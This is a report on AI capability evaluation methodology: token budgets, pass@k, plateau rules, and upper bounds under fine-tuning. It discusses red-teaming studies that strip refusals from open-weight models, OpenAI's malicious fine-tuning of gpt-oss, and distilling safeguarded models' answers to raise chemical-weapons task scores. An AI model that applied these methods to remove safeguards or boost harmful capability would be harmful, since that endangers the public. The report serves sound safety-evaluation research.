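If a model solves 30% of its tasks, the other 70% may have been beyond it, or the evaluators may have stopped it too early. A reader can't tell which without knowing the limits the evaluators set. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (UK AI Security Institute, March 2026) gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The token limit alone could determine whether that model falls under a capability threshold.

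### How to calculate pass@k

Evaluators usually run an agent n times on a task, count the c runs that succeed, and estimate the chance that at least one of k attempts would succeed:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs that all failed. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that k runs chosen at random include no success.

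Suppose 3 of 12 runs on a task succeed. There are C(12, 4) = 495 possible sets of four runs, and C(9, 4) = 126 of them contain only failures. So pass@4 is 1 − 126/495, or about 0.75, compared with 0.25 for a single attempt. The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks.

A benchmark's single-attempt average isn't enough to work out pass@4, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in four attempts. For example, a model with a 25% chance of solving each task and a model that always solves a quarter of the tasks and never solves the rest both score 25% with one attempt. With four attempts, the first model's score rises to 68%, while the second's stays at 25%.

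The formula also needs at least k runs. If every run fails, it gives zero for every k, even though a model with a true success rate of 5% has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. To estimate the success rate over more attempts than they ran, evaluators have to extrapolate, as OpenAI did for its gpt-oss models.

### When a retry is worth something

Ten attempts help an attacker only if the attacker can tell which one worked. In hacking this is usually easy. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, point out that intruders can see whether they got in, and that a broken code yields readable text. It is much harder for a novice with ten laboratory protocols from a chatbot, who would have to try each one at the bench. Pass@10 overstates the help this novice gets, because the evaluator picks out the good protocol using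 an answer key that the novice doesn't have.

The UK institute's technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much feedback helps models that can resubmit answers. In one condition, models were told whether each answer was right, and in the other they were told only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, resubmission added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without.

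Even the 9.3 points are generous, since the researchers counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right. When they scored only the first or last answer, results fell on most of the benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A small pilot suggested that a user without an answer key could recover much of this loss on some benchmarks by having another model choose the best answer.

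Retries also help only if a failed attempt doesn't prevent the next one. Wei and colleagues distinguish between environments that an attacker can reset and those where the effects of earlier attempts persist. Someone taking apart a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like. A login page that locks the account after a few wrong passwords gives them roughly one chance, so the relevant figure is pass@1. An attacker who doesn't care whom they break into has more chances, because they can try another company after being locked out of one.

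### What an attacker can do with $36

Wei and colleagues asked how much someone could improve a hacking agent on a small budget and without outside help. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, in an existing scaffold. The main tasks came from InterCode CTF, a set of exercises from a competition for high school students. In each exercise, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers removed ten broken exercises and split the rest into 54 for development and 36 for testing.

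They tried five modifications:

1. Repeated sampling, which means running the agent again from the start.
2. More rounds of interaction within a run.
3. Prompt refinement, in which the model reads its own failed run and writes advice for the next one.
4. Self-training, or fine-tuning the model on its own successful runs.
5. Workflow refinement, in which the model proposes changes to its scaffold and keeps those that score well on the development tasks.

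The first three use compute while the agent is attacking a target. Self-training and workflow refinement use it beforehand, and the attacker can then use the improved agent against any number of targets. The agent had no browser, no human hints and no stronger model to learn from.

The unmodified agent had an average success rate of 0.58 with a single attempt of up to 20 rounds. The researchers then allowed 8 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, which cost less than $36 at Amazon's prices. This was enough for 33 attempts of 20 rounds, 5 attempts of 50 rounds, or 15 cycles of prompt refinement. Prompt refinement did best, raising the success rate by more than 40%, from 0.58 to above 0.81.

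Part of that gain comes from making many attempts instead of one. But prompt refinement also beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts, so the model's changes to its own prompt evidently helped. A pass@k score based on identical retries therefore understates what an attacker can do by changing the prompt between tries.

The compute budget produced smaller gains in environments that can't be reset. Adding rounds improved results up to about 40 rounds, which took 2.5 GPU-hours, but continuing to 80 brought no further improvement. Self-training took 7.1 GPU-hours, including the final test. Workflow refinement took about two GPU-hours per cycle, and its results tended to improve but varied a lot from one cycle to the next.

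For self-training, the researchers ran the agent once over the development tasks and kept its 33 successful runs. After five training passes over these runs, the model did better on the test tasks for every number of attempts they tried. Ten passes raised its single-attempt score on the development tasks further, but its answers became less varied and it did worse when it had many attempts. An evaluator who compares the two versions on one attempt could easily judge the ten-pass version more capable, even though it is less useful to an attacker who can try many times.

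The 40% figure shouldn't be applied to current models, because it comes from 36 fairly easy exercises and a model that is now old. The researchers also picked the best setting of each method by its score on the test tasks, which inflates the result somewhat. But they left out web browsing, hand-written hints and reinforcement learning, all of which an attacker could add. The cost is the more durable finding. If simple methods help this much for $36, an evaluator can't assume that an attacker couldn't afford them.

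### What seven earlier evaluations varied

Wei and colleagues also checked which of their five modifications earlier cyber evaluations had tried. They looked at four academic works (InterCode, NYU CTF, Cybench and EnIGMA), OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the British and American institutes' joint report on OpenAI's o1.

| Evaluation | Attempts per task | Varied the limit on rounds? |
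|---|---|---|
| InterCode | No repeated attempts | Yes, from 1 to 10 |
| NYU CTF | 5 | No |
| Cybench | 3 | No |
| EnIGMA | No repeated attempts | No |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 12, estimated from 16 runs | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | No |
| British and American institutes, o1 | 10 | Yes, from 1 to 100 |

None of the seven reports used prompt refinement, self-training or workflow refinement. Only the report on o1 both repeated attempts and varied the number of rounds.

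Thirty attempts may well be enough, but readers can't tell from the number alone. Wei and colleagues want evaluators, at a minimum, to state their limits on attempts and rounds, raise both until the score stops rising, and publish the evidence that it has stopped.

### What longer runs add

Until late 2025, evaluators had a reasonable case for keeping runs short. According to AISI, many models soon lost track of what they were doing or couldn't recover from a mistake, so raising the limit mostly led to more failures. This changed with the models released around November 2025. AISI and the security company Irregular each ran private cyber tasks with much higher limits, 50 million tokens per run at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular, and found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual limit. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million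 to 50 million tokens.

These runs were fairly cheap. At the 50-million limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 to about $20 for most challenges and approached $100 for a few hard ones. Evaluators pay more than an attacker with one target because they must run many tasks several times each.

AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model goes from 5% to 30% as the budget grows from 2 million to 50 million tokens. That is about 4.6 doublings, each adding roughly 5 points, and the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per run. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes a similar pattern for repeated sampling, with a nearly straight line between about 20% and 80% when the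 x-axis is logarithmic. The line must eventually flatten because no score can exceed 100%.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) extends this work to software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and medicine. It also offers an explanation for the steady rise. Across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's cyber tasks, the fewest tokens that any agent needed grew with the time a skilled person would take. The relationship is a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. With an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person sixty times as long needs sixty times as many tokens. (AISI's own illustration, thousands of tokens for a minute's work and billions for a week's, climbs much faster than that and is best taken loosely.)

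A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Outside cybersecurity, the gains are uneven. The technical paper tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five other benchmarks. The table shows how much the average score rose when the researchers increased the budget beyond what published evaluations typically use. The last column shows the result when they split the larger budget among ten independent runs and counted a task as solved if any run solved it.

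| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain from the larger budget | Further gain from ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 6.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
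| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 28.3 |

The FrontierMath figures are rough because the researchers used only 12 problems. The two HealthBench columns use different scales, since the last one counts answers that scored above a cut-off instead of averaging the scores.

The gains on software tasks are small compared with those in AISI's post, mostly because the starting points differ. The post reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. Published evaluations of software agents already allow up to 7.3 million or 16 million tokens, and most of the improvement comes before that. Evaluators would therefore miss a lot by stopping at 1 million tokens but little by stopping at these larger budgets, at least with this scaffold.

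### Trends measured at a fixed limit

Researchers often track progress by the time horizon, which AISI measures at an 80% success rate for its cyber tasks and METR measures at 50%. Using a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, but noted that the limit might cause it to underestimate what models can do.

With a limit of 50 million tokens, the horizon of the best current models rises from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the trend is also about 60% steeper at this higher limit. That divides the doubling time by 1.6, so a horizon that appears to double every eight months at the lower limit would double every five at the higher one.

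The slope changes because newer models gain more from the extra tokens. A strong new model can do long tasks that an old one can't, and a low limit cuts those tasks off. Testing every model at 2.5 million tokens therefore misses more of each successive model's ability, even though the conditions are identical. This can make progress look slower than it is, and a forecast based on those scores will then predict that models reach a threshold later than they actually will.

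These figures apply to narrow cyber tasks, and the 14-hour estimate presumably depends on a few very long ones. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. The general trend is still well supported, as the technical paper found that newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks it analysed this way and solved them more consistently on five. Their token savings were less even.

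Retries show the opposite trend. On all five benchmarks in the table, newer models gained less than older ones from having their budget split among ten runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Allowing many short attempts suited the models of 2024, but it may therefore be a poor way to spend the same money now.

### How to tell whether a limit was high enough

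The usual remedy is what METR (2026) calls the "score at practical plateau", the score at the point where more compute adds very little. Evaluators can check for a plateau using only the runs made at the highest compute limit, by counting any run that had not yet succeeded at a lower limit as a failure at that lower limit. METR plotted the resulting curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, saw no clear plateau at 8 million tokens, and repeated the test with 32 million.

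*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* gives an exact rule. Let y(B) be the score in percentage points at budget B. The slope at the limit is

g = (y(limit) − y(limit/2)) / log₁₀(2),

which is the number of points the model would gain from ten times the budget if the recent rate continued. If g is below 1, the researchers treat the curve as having nearly levelled off.

This rule is strict on a large benchmark. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, a curve passes only if at most one of the 500 runs first succeeds in the second half of its budget. On FrontierMath, with 12 tasks and 60 runs in total, a single late success makes the curve fail. But even with no late successes, 60 runs can't rule out a true late-success rate of nearly 5%.

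By this rule, all ten models tested on AISI's set of narrow cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, and all six tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million. All six levelled off on HealthBench within the usual budget. The cyber scores are therefore lower bounds, even for the scaffold and tasks AISI used.

If scores are still rising at the longest run allowed, the limit was too low. A plateau is harder to interpret, because using the compute another way may still raise the score. On HealthBench, longer runs added almost nothing, but ten separate runs added 28 points. An evaluator who tested only longer runs would have missed most of the improvement available to a user who can recognise a good answer.

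Curves can also be flat before they rise. METR notes that the plateau rule assumes steadily shrinking returns, and The Last Ones breaks that assumption if the evaluators count only complete attacks. The score is then zero at both 5 million and 20 million tokens. AISI avoids this by also counting how many of the attack's 32 steps a model completes.

Sometimes the plateau comes from the software. Wei and colleagues saw no gain beyond 40 rounds, but their agent often got stuck repeating a command, and they mention that a scaffold that never trims its history can fill the context window. AISI's scaffold summarises old material to prevent that, but it also ends a run when another model judges that three answers in a row mean the same thing. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, 92% to 100% of the unsolved runs ended because of such repetition, not because they ran out of tokens. Most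 of those runs would probably have failed anyway, but nobody can know whether prompting the agent to try a different approach would have helped.

Evaluators should therefore check whether scores plateau with more attempts as well as with longer runs, using a scaffold that can handle long runs. Many will struggle to afford this. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the cost of compute is soaring and that some testers have far less time with models before release than they used to. AISI is trying to work out "minimum informative budgets" and to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, but it lists forecasting as an open question.

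### Bounds for a named budget

Nobody has an unlimited budget, so an upper bound on an agent's capability doesn't need to hold for every budget. A bound that did would rule out almost nothing. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which approaches 100% as k grows for any p above zero. Given a reliable check and enough time, even random typing will produce a password.

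The objection does much less to justify the limits evaluators actually use. An amateur can afford both the $10 runs that revealed new abilities at AISI and Wei and colleagues' $36. Benchmarks also often give models fewer resources than they give people. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*, joelbkr cites PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce machine learning papers. People scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. joelbkr acknowledges that the agents' shorter time limit may have been reasonable in April 2025, when the best models stopped improving after a few hours.

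Long runs don't seem to be getting more expensive relative to human labour. Redwood Research used METR's public data to compare the cost of a model's tokens with the cost of paying a person to do the same task. For tasks that each model completes half the time, the ratio of token cost to human cost has not risen as models have improved.

To choose a budget, Irregular suggests looking at cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget grows, this figure tends to fall at first and then rise as hopeless runs continue for longer. AISI recommends finding the budget at which it is lowest, to measure ability without overspending.

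The low point is a sensible guide to what is economical, but it can be too low for an upper bound. In a hypothetical example, ten runs at $10 each produce six successes, and ten runs at $40 each produce seven, so each success costs about $17 on the first budget and about $57 on the second. A business would choose the first, but an attacker who expects to extort a million dollars from one particular target would pay for the second, so the evaluation needs to cover the seventh success as well.

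METR's "expenditure horizon" has a similar weakness for this purpose. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes it as the budget at which a model and a person cost the same for an equal improvement. Beyond that budget, a rational employer would hire the person, but a lone attacker may have no expert to hire and would keep paying for the model.

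The budget therefore has to come from an assumption about who the attacker is and what success is worth to them. Once someone has chosen it, the notation from the start of this report needs only a small change. Write A(B) for the modifications that cost no more than B, counting attempts and run length as modifications. The claim is then that

max over A(B) of s(M + a) < threshold.

A report could state such a claim like this: "With up to $500 of compute per target, in any mix of attempts and run length, with reliable feedback and a target that can be reset, the model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks in either of two scaffolds. Doubling the budget added less than one percentage point." Readers who disagree with the $500 limit can still see what the evaluators assumed. The claim doesn't cover fine-tuning or a third scaffold, because the budget specifies only how much an attacker spends, and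 the evaluators may not have found the best way to spend it.

One-off costs should be listed separately from per-target costs. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, collecting the successful runs and training on them took about 6 of the 7.1 GPU-hours, or less than $27. An attacker with one target would spend all of that on it, but an attacker with a thousand targets would spend less than three cents on each, so it would be wrong to exclude training from a per-target budget because of its cost.

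In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Brown proposes that evaluators publish curves of performance against compute, and that developers' safety frameworks allow for "realistic high-compute use". With a curve, readers can look up the score for whatever budget they assume an attacker has, as long as that budget is within the tested range.

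A budget in dollars also needs a date, because token prices change. At AISI's average of about $10 per run, $1,000 bought about 100 runs of up to 50 million tokens in March 2026. If the price of tokens halves, $1,000 will buy about 200 such runs, and a bound that was correct in March for an attacker with $1,000 may then be wrong even though the model hasn't changed.

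## Fine-tuning after the evaluation

Unlike tools, scaffolds and longer runs, fine-tuning after an evaluation changes the model's weights, so people may end up using a model that nobody has tested. Whether an evaluation needs to cover this depends on who could fine-tune the model and what the fine-tuning could achieve.

### Who can retrain a model

Anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune an open-weight model after its evaluation. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, contrasts this with a hosted model, which the developer can update, restrict or withdraw.

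Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sorts the people who might misuse such a model into four groups. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools and don't modify the weights. Skilled developers can fine-tune the model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agent software around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to a developer's own.

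Once a professional team has removed a model's refusals and uploaded the result, an ordinary user only has to download it. So evaluators can't leave out fine-tuning just because most users wouldn't know how to do it. Meta used roughly this reasoning in its preparedness report for Code World Model, an open-weight model from 2025. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, and therefore did not test malicious fine-tuning.

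The size of the largest open models gives some protection, because they need a lot of hardware just to run. Tse and colleagues think this concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors.

Customers of a fine-tuning service have less freedom. They upload data, the developer does the training, and the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can inspect the data and close the account. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers can write training data that passes moderation, so this screening is not reliable. But customers can do only what the service offers, and an evaluator can test that by using the service as a customer would.

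Someone who steals a model's weights can do whatever a person who downloads an open model can, and could also publish them. The developer may not discover the theft for some time, and until then won't know that a conclusion that relied on the weights being secure may no longer hold.

The developer has better data and infrastructure than anyone else, and it routinely retrains its models. It is also the easiest case to handle, because it knows when it has changed a model and can repeat the tests. Tse and colleagues want developers to re-test the affected parts after any material change to the training data, the training methods, the architecture, the model's tools and agent abilities, or the form of release.

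### Uncovering an ability and adding one

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score on a dangerous-capability evaluation by uncovering an ability the model already has. A model may be able to answer a question about a pathogen but refuse to, and a little training removes the refusal. Fine-tuning can also add knowledge or skill that the model lacked. The clearest example is the fine-tuning attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which had not been trained on the hazardous biology and learned it slowly.

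Fine-tuning that uncovers an ability already in the weights has a natural end. Evaluators can train until the model stops refusing, check that its general ability has survived, and measure what it can do. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) call the difference between the safety-trained and helpful-only versions the safety gap. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that this gap widens as models get larger, which would make testing only the released version increasingly misleading.

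Fine-tuning that adds new abilities has no fixed endpoint, because the result depends on the trainer's data, methods and computing power. If one team fails to add an ability, that shows only what the team could do with its own resources. For a test to be useful, evaluators therefore have to vary the amount of data and training, check whether scores on unseen tasks are still rising, and consider who might have better data. Testing a helpful-only model doesn't address these questions, because it only uncovers abilities the model already has.

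It can be hard to tell whether fine-tuning has uncovered an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. In METR's experiment, OpenAI's training raised GPT-4's success rate by 25 points, probably by doing some of both. A gain that appears after a few hundred examples more likely comes from uncovering an ability, since so few examples can't teach much. If the score keeps rising through thousands of examples, the model is probably learning something new. Training a model to search the web fits neither description well, because the facts it finds are never in its weights.

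### How refusals hold up under retraining

TamperBench tests how much harmful behavior tampering can uncover in a model. Hossain and colleagues tampered with 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, using nine methods on each. Most of the methods involved fine-tuning, some of it on harmless data. For each model and method, they tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how fully, specifically and convincingly the model answered dangerous requests.

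They also required that the model lose no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge. Without that condition, the results would be misleading. One model, Qwen3-8B, became very compliant, but its score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%, so its help would probably not be very useful.

Even with the condition, every model's worst-case harmfulness was above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, so a company that adapts a model to its own field can weaken the model's refusals without meaning to.

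Five of the 21 models carried published defences against tampering. The most effective defence lowered the worst case by 0.12, but even before any attack that model scored about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the undefended version. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some did help against a much weaker attack; one, with its settings tuned, cut harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. This may explain why papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers have found that the best defences withstand several hundred.

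TamperBench's main experiment covers only small models, although early trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results. It also leaves out defences that keep knowledge out of a model, such as O'Brien and colleagues' filtering. A high score shows that a model complies convincingly, but not that its chemistry is correct. Still, TamperBench establishes fairly well that an upper bound on an open-weight model's capabilities has to come from what the model can't do after somebody has removed its refusals.

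### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI tried to find such a bound before it released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller sister model in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it, which they call malicious fine-tuning.

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an adversary who knows machine learning, can collect data on harmful tasks, and has a high compute budget, for example seven figures in US dollars. The adversary also has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well, but lacks the expertise and compute to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

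That last assumption has to rest more on expertise than on compute. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At the hourly price in Wei and colleagues' $36 experiment, this comes to a little under $9.5 million, also a seven-figure sum. That figure excludes staff, data and failed experiments, though, and anyone who could build such a model would have little need to get ahead by retraining OpenAI's.

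OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, without a meaningful drop in its score on a general science test. This helpful-only version was the baseline for everything that followed.

#### Biology

OpenAI trained the biology version to use a browser while it reasoned. The training data combined public and internal sets of biology questions with the browsing data used for OpenAI's deep research agent. In early results, the model was weakest at finding faults in laboratory protocols, so the researchers also built a set of protocols with planted errors to train it on.

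The table shows where the model ended up on the four main tests. The expert scores come from the study and the model card.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss | Against OpenAI's o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | 20% | Above the experts | Below |
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 80% for the consensus, 63% for a strong individual | Between the two | One point above in the study, below in the model card |
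| Faults in published protocols | 54% | Below the experts | Below |
| Faults in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below the experts | Below |

The two verdicts on practical know-how differ because the study used a near-final version of the model and the card used the released one.

Scores rose substantially during training, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the browser and to the model no longer refusing. The released model had scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them. So OpenAI mostly revealed abilities the model already had and gave it a browser. OpenAI tried hardest to add a skill by having the model practice on faulty protocols, but the model still fell short of the experts. The skill may be hard to teach, or the practice material may not have been good enough.

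OpenAI also checked whether more computation would help. On the multiple-choice test of practical know-how, it had several copies of the model answer each question and took the most common answer, but this did not improve the score.

#### Cybersecurity

For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, the kind of exercise that Wei and colleagues used. The model had a terminal with standard security tools and a browser that could not open sites with published solutions. The researchers held back professional-level challenges and five simulated networks for the final test.

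The scores barely changed. On the professional challenges, the trained model scored slightly higher than before, but the difference was within the margin of error, and it was 3 points behind o3, according to the model card. No model completed an attack on any of the simulated networks without help.

Web browsing and the removal of refusals had helped in biology but were no use on the cyber tasks. The original model never refused these tasks. It didn't try to browse in 74% of runs, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking. It misjudged how long commands would take, mishandled its tools and gave up too early on promising ideas, all of which OpenAI had already tried to fix in its general training.

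OpenAI then tried other methods, including fine-tuning the model on successful runs by a precursor of o3 and having the model propose several actions at each step and pick the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

Simple repetition remained. To estimate how far it could go, the researchers fitted this curve to the scores they had:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. If α is 1, this is the ordinary formula for independent attempts. A smaller α allows for attempts that fail for the same reason. With α = 0.5, for example, 16 attempts are equivalent to four independent ones. The fitted curve reaches 75% on the professional challenges after about 367 attempts.

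Wallace and colleagues say that so many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, but may be feasible for a well-resourced actor searching open-source code offline. The second claim could be stronger, because the number of attempts would barely limit the adversary assumed in the study when the search is offline. With a million dollars, that adversary could spend over $2,700 on each of the 367 attempts, and gpt-oss-120b runs on a single GPU, according to its model card.

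### What the comparison with o3 supports

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b "did not reach High capability" in biology or cybersecurity even after this training. The study supports the verdict by comparison. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was, on the whole, no better than o3. In the notation used earlier, with M for gpt-oss and T for the training that OpenAI tried, the argument is

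max over T of s(M + a) ≤ s(o3) < High.

In biology, the second inequality held only narrowly. METR (2025), which reviewed the methods for OpenAI, describes o3 as close to the High threshold. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time, and only its result on the fourth, which used faulty published protocols, kept it below the threshold. The margin for the first inequality was also small. In tests run with SecureBio, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average, which left little margin for the possibility that an attacker could fine-tune it better than OpenAI had.

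Readers can't tell how far the model's results were from the threshold, because OpenAI has not published the threshold. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't share them or the reasoning behind them.

The other weak point is whether T was large enough. Wallace and colleagues say themselves that they may have fallen short of the model's maximum, for three reasons:

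- Their training sets were fairly small and left out some skills. The cyber set had no real flaws of the kind that nobody has yet discovered.
- Their scaffolds were basic. Other researchers have improved results with agents that keep track of their progress and hand work to subagents.
- They did no further pretraining, the long first stage in which a model absorbs most of its knowledge. Somebody could put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

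OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology sources in gpt-oss's pretraining data, but not in that of o4-mini, a model of similar general ability. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well in biology. This suggests an attacker would gain little by training gpt-oss on the missing text. It is weaker evidence about the documents OpenAI removed completely, because a model may learn much more from a new kind of text than from more of a kind it has already seen.

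The study's main strength is that OpenAI did the work. Few attackers can match OpenAI at reinforcement learning, so it makes a good "bounding adversary" in Redwood Research's sense. It is a less convincing stand-in for people with better data, such as a state weapons programme. METR notes a case that the threat model excludes, in which a biology start-up does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the weights. The start-up would have specialist data and no bad intentions, and an attacker would get the retrained model for free.

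METR's review improved the work but covered only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations. It says OpenAI carried out five of the six most urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth, which concerned the thresholds. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication.

So the study supports roughly this bound: a team as good as OpenAI's could not get gpt-oss-120b clearly past o3 on these tests with the methods of August 2025, small datasets, a basic browser or terminal and no further pretraining. It is good evidence about what attackers with no better data or software could achieve. OpenAI's own wording is less consistent. In the model card, OpenAI describes the biology tests as designed to find "upper-bound capabilities" but writes that the hacking scores "likely represent lower bounds".

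For AI self-improvement, OpenAI tested a version of the model trained not to refuse requests, but did not train it to improve at this skill. Wallace and colleagues argue that the model was far from the High threshold and that a little more training was unlikely to change this, since OpenAI had already trained it on many software and research tasks. Their argument is reasonable, but nobody tested it.

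### Marginal risk and stronger open models

OpenAI's second argument for releasing gpt-oss was that doing so would add little danger, because other open models could already do nearly as much as gpt-oss could after retraining. This added danger is called marginal risk, as opposed to the absolute risk that a model poses regardless of what else is available.

The argument that gpt-oss adds little danger is less sensitive to weak elicitation. OpenAI compared its fine-tuned model with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking without fine-tuning those three. The comparison therefore understates what the rivals could do and makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them, which biases the result against OpenAI's argument.

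However, the comparison depends heavily on when OpenAI made it. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, and OpenAI says these models had caught up with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, it would have had only DeepSeek's model to compare with, and its decision would have been harder.

Attackers can now start from stronger open models than were available then, which further supports the marginal verdict on gpt-oss but not the absolute one. These models also let the next developer make the same argument, because its model only has to be close to the best one already out. Suppose the threshold is 60 and the best open model scores 50. Four developers in turn each release a model that scores 3 points higher than the last, and each correctly says that its own release changes little. The fourth model scores 62, which is above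 the threshold.

Wallace and colleagues warn about this and ask developers to consider absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues raise the same concern, but part of their own scheme has the same problem because it would allow lighter evaluation for releases well below the frontier of closed models. As that frontier rises, a model can be well below it and still exceed the level that OpenAI called High in 2025.

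A developer in 2026 also cannot easily reuse the comparison with o3. Hossain and colleagues put the lag between open and closed frontier models at only several months, and o3 dates from April 2025, so the best open models of 2026 are probably past it before anyone fine-tunes them. OpenAI began treating its own ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025. To make an absolute claim about a leading open model, a developer now needs to argue directly that the model falls short, because it will rarely be able to argue that the model is weaker than o3.

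### Training on another model's answers

An upper bound on a model's capabilities could prove too low after release, even if the developer tested every kind of fine-tuning available at the time, because some of the best training material comes from other models.

Developers openly train models on the outputs of stronger ones, which they call distillation. Meta, for example, distilled its open-weight Muse Glimmer from its larger model Muse, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues examined whether distillation also works for dangerous abilities when the stronger model has safeguards, in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (2026). They took open models whose refusals had already been removed, fine-tuned them on a closed model's answers to harmless-looking questions, and tested them on eight tasks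 related to chemical weapons.

They measured the share of the gap between the two models that the training closed:

(score after training − score before) / (closed model's score − score before)

Training Llama 3.3 70B on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed about 39% of the gap. Training on the open model's own answers or on chemistry textbooks helped little or even reduced performance, so the improvement came from the stronger model's answers and not just from extra training. In a matched comparison, harmful answers closed 51% of the gap and harmless ones closed 34%, so the safeguards did make a difference.

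The most important result for an upper bound came from changing the teacher model. When fine-tuned on answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus, the same Llama model closed 71% of the same gap, starting from the same original weights.

With made-up scores, suppose the open model starts at 30, the older closed model scores 80, and the threshold is 60. Training that closes 39% of the gap brings the open model to 49.5, so its developer reports that it is below the threshold even after this kind of training. A year later, a better closed model is released, the same training closes 71% of that gap, and the open model reaches 65.5. The developer's tests were sound, but set A now includes a member that did not exist when the developer ran them.

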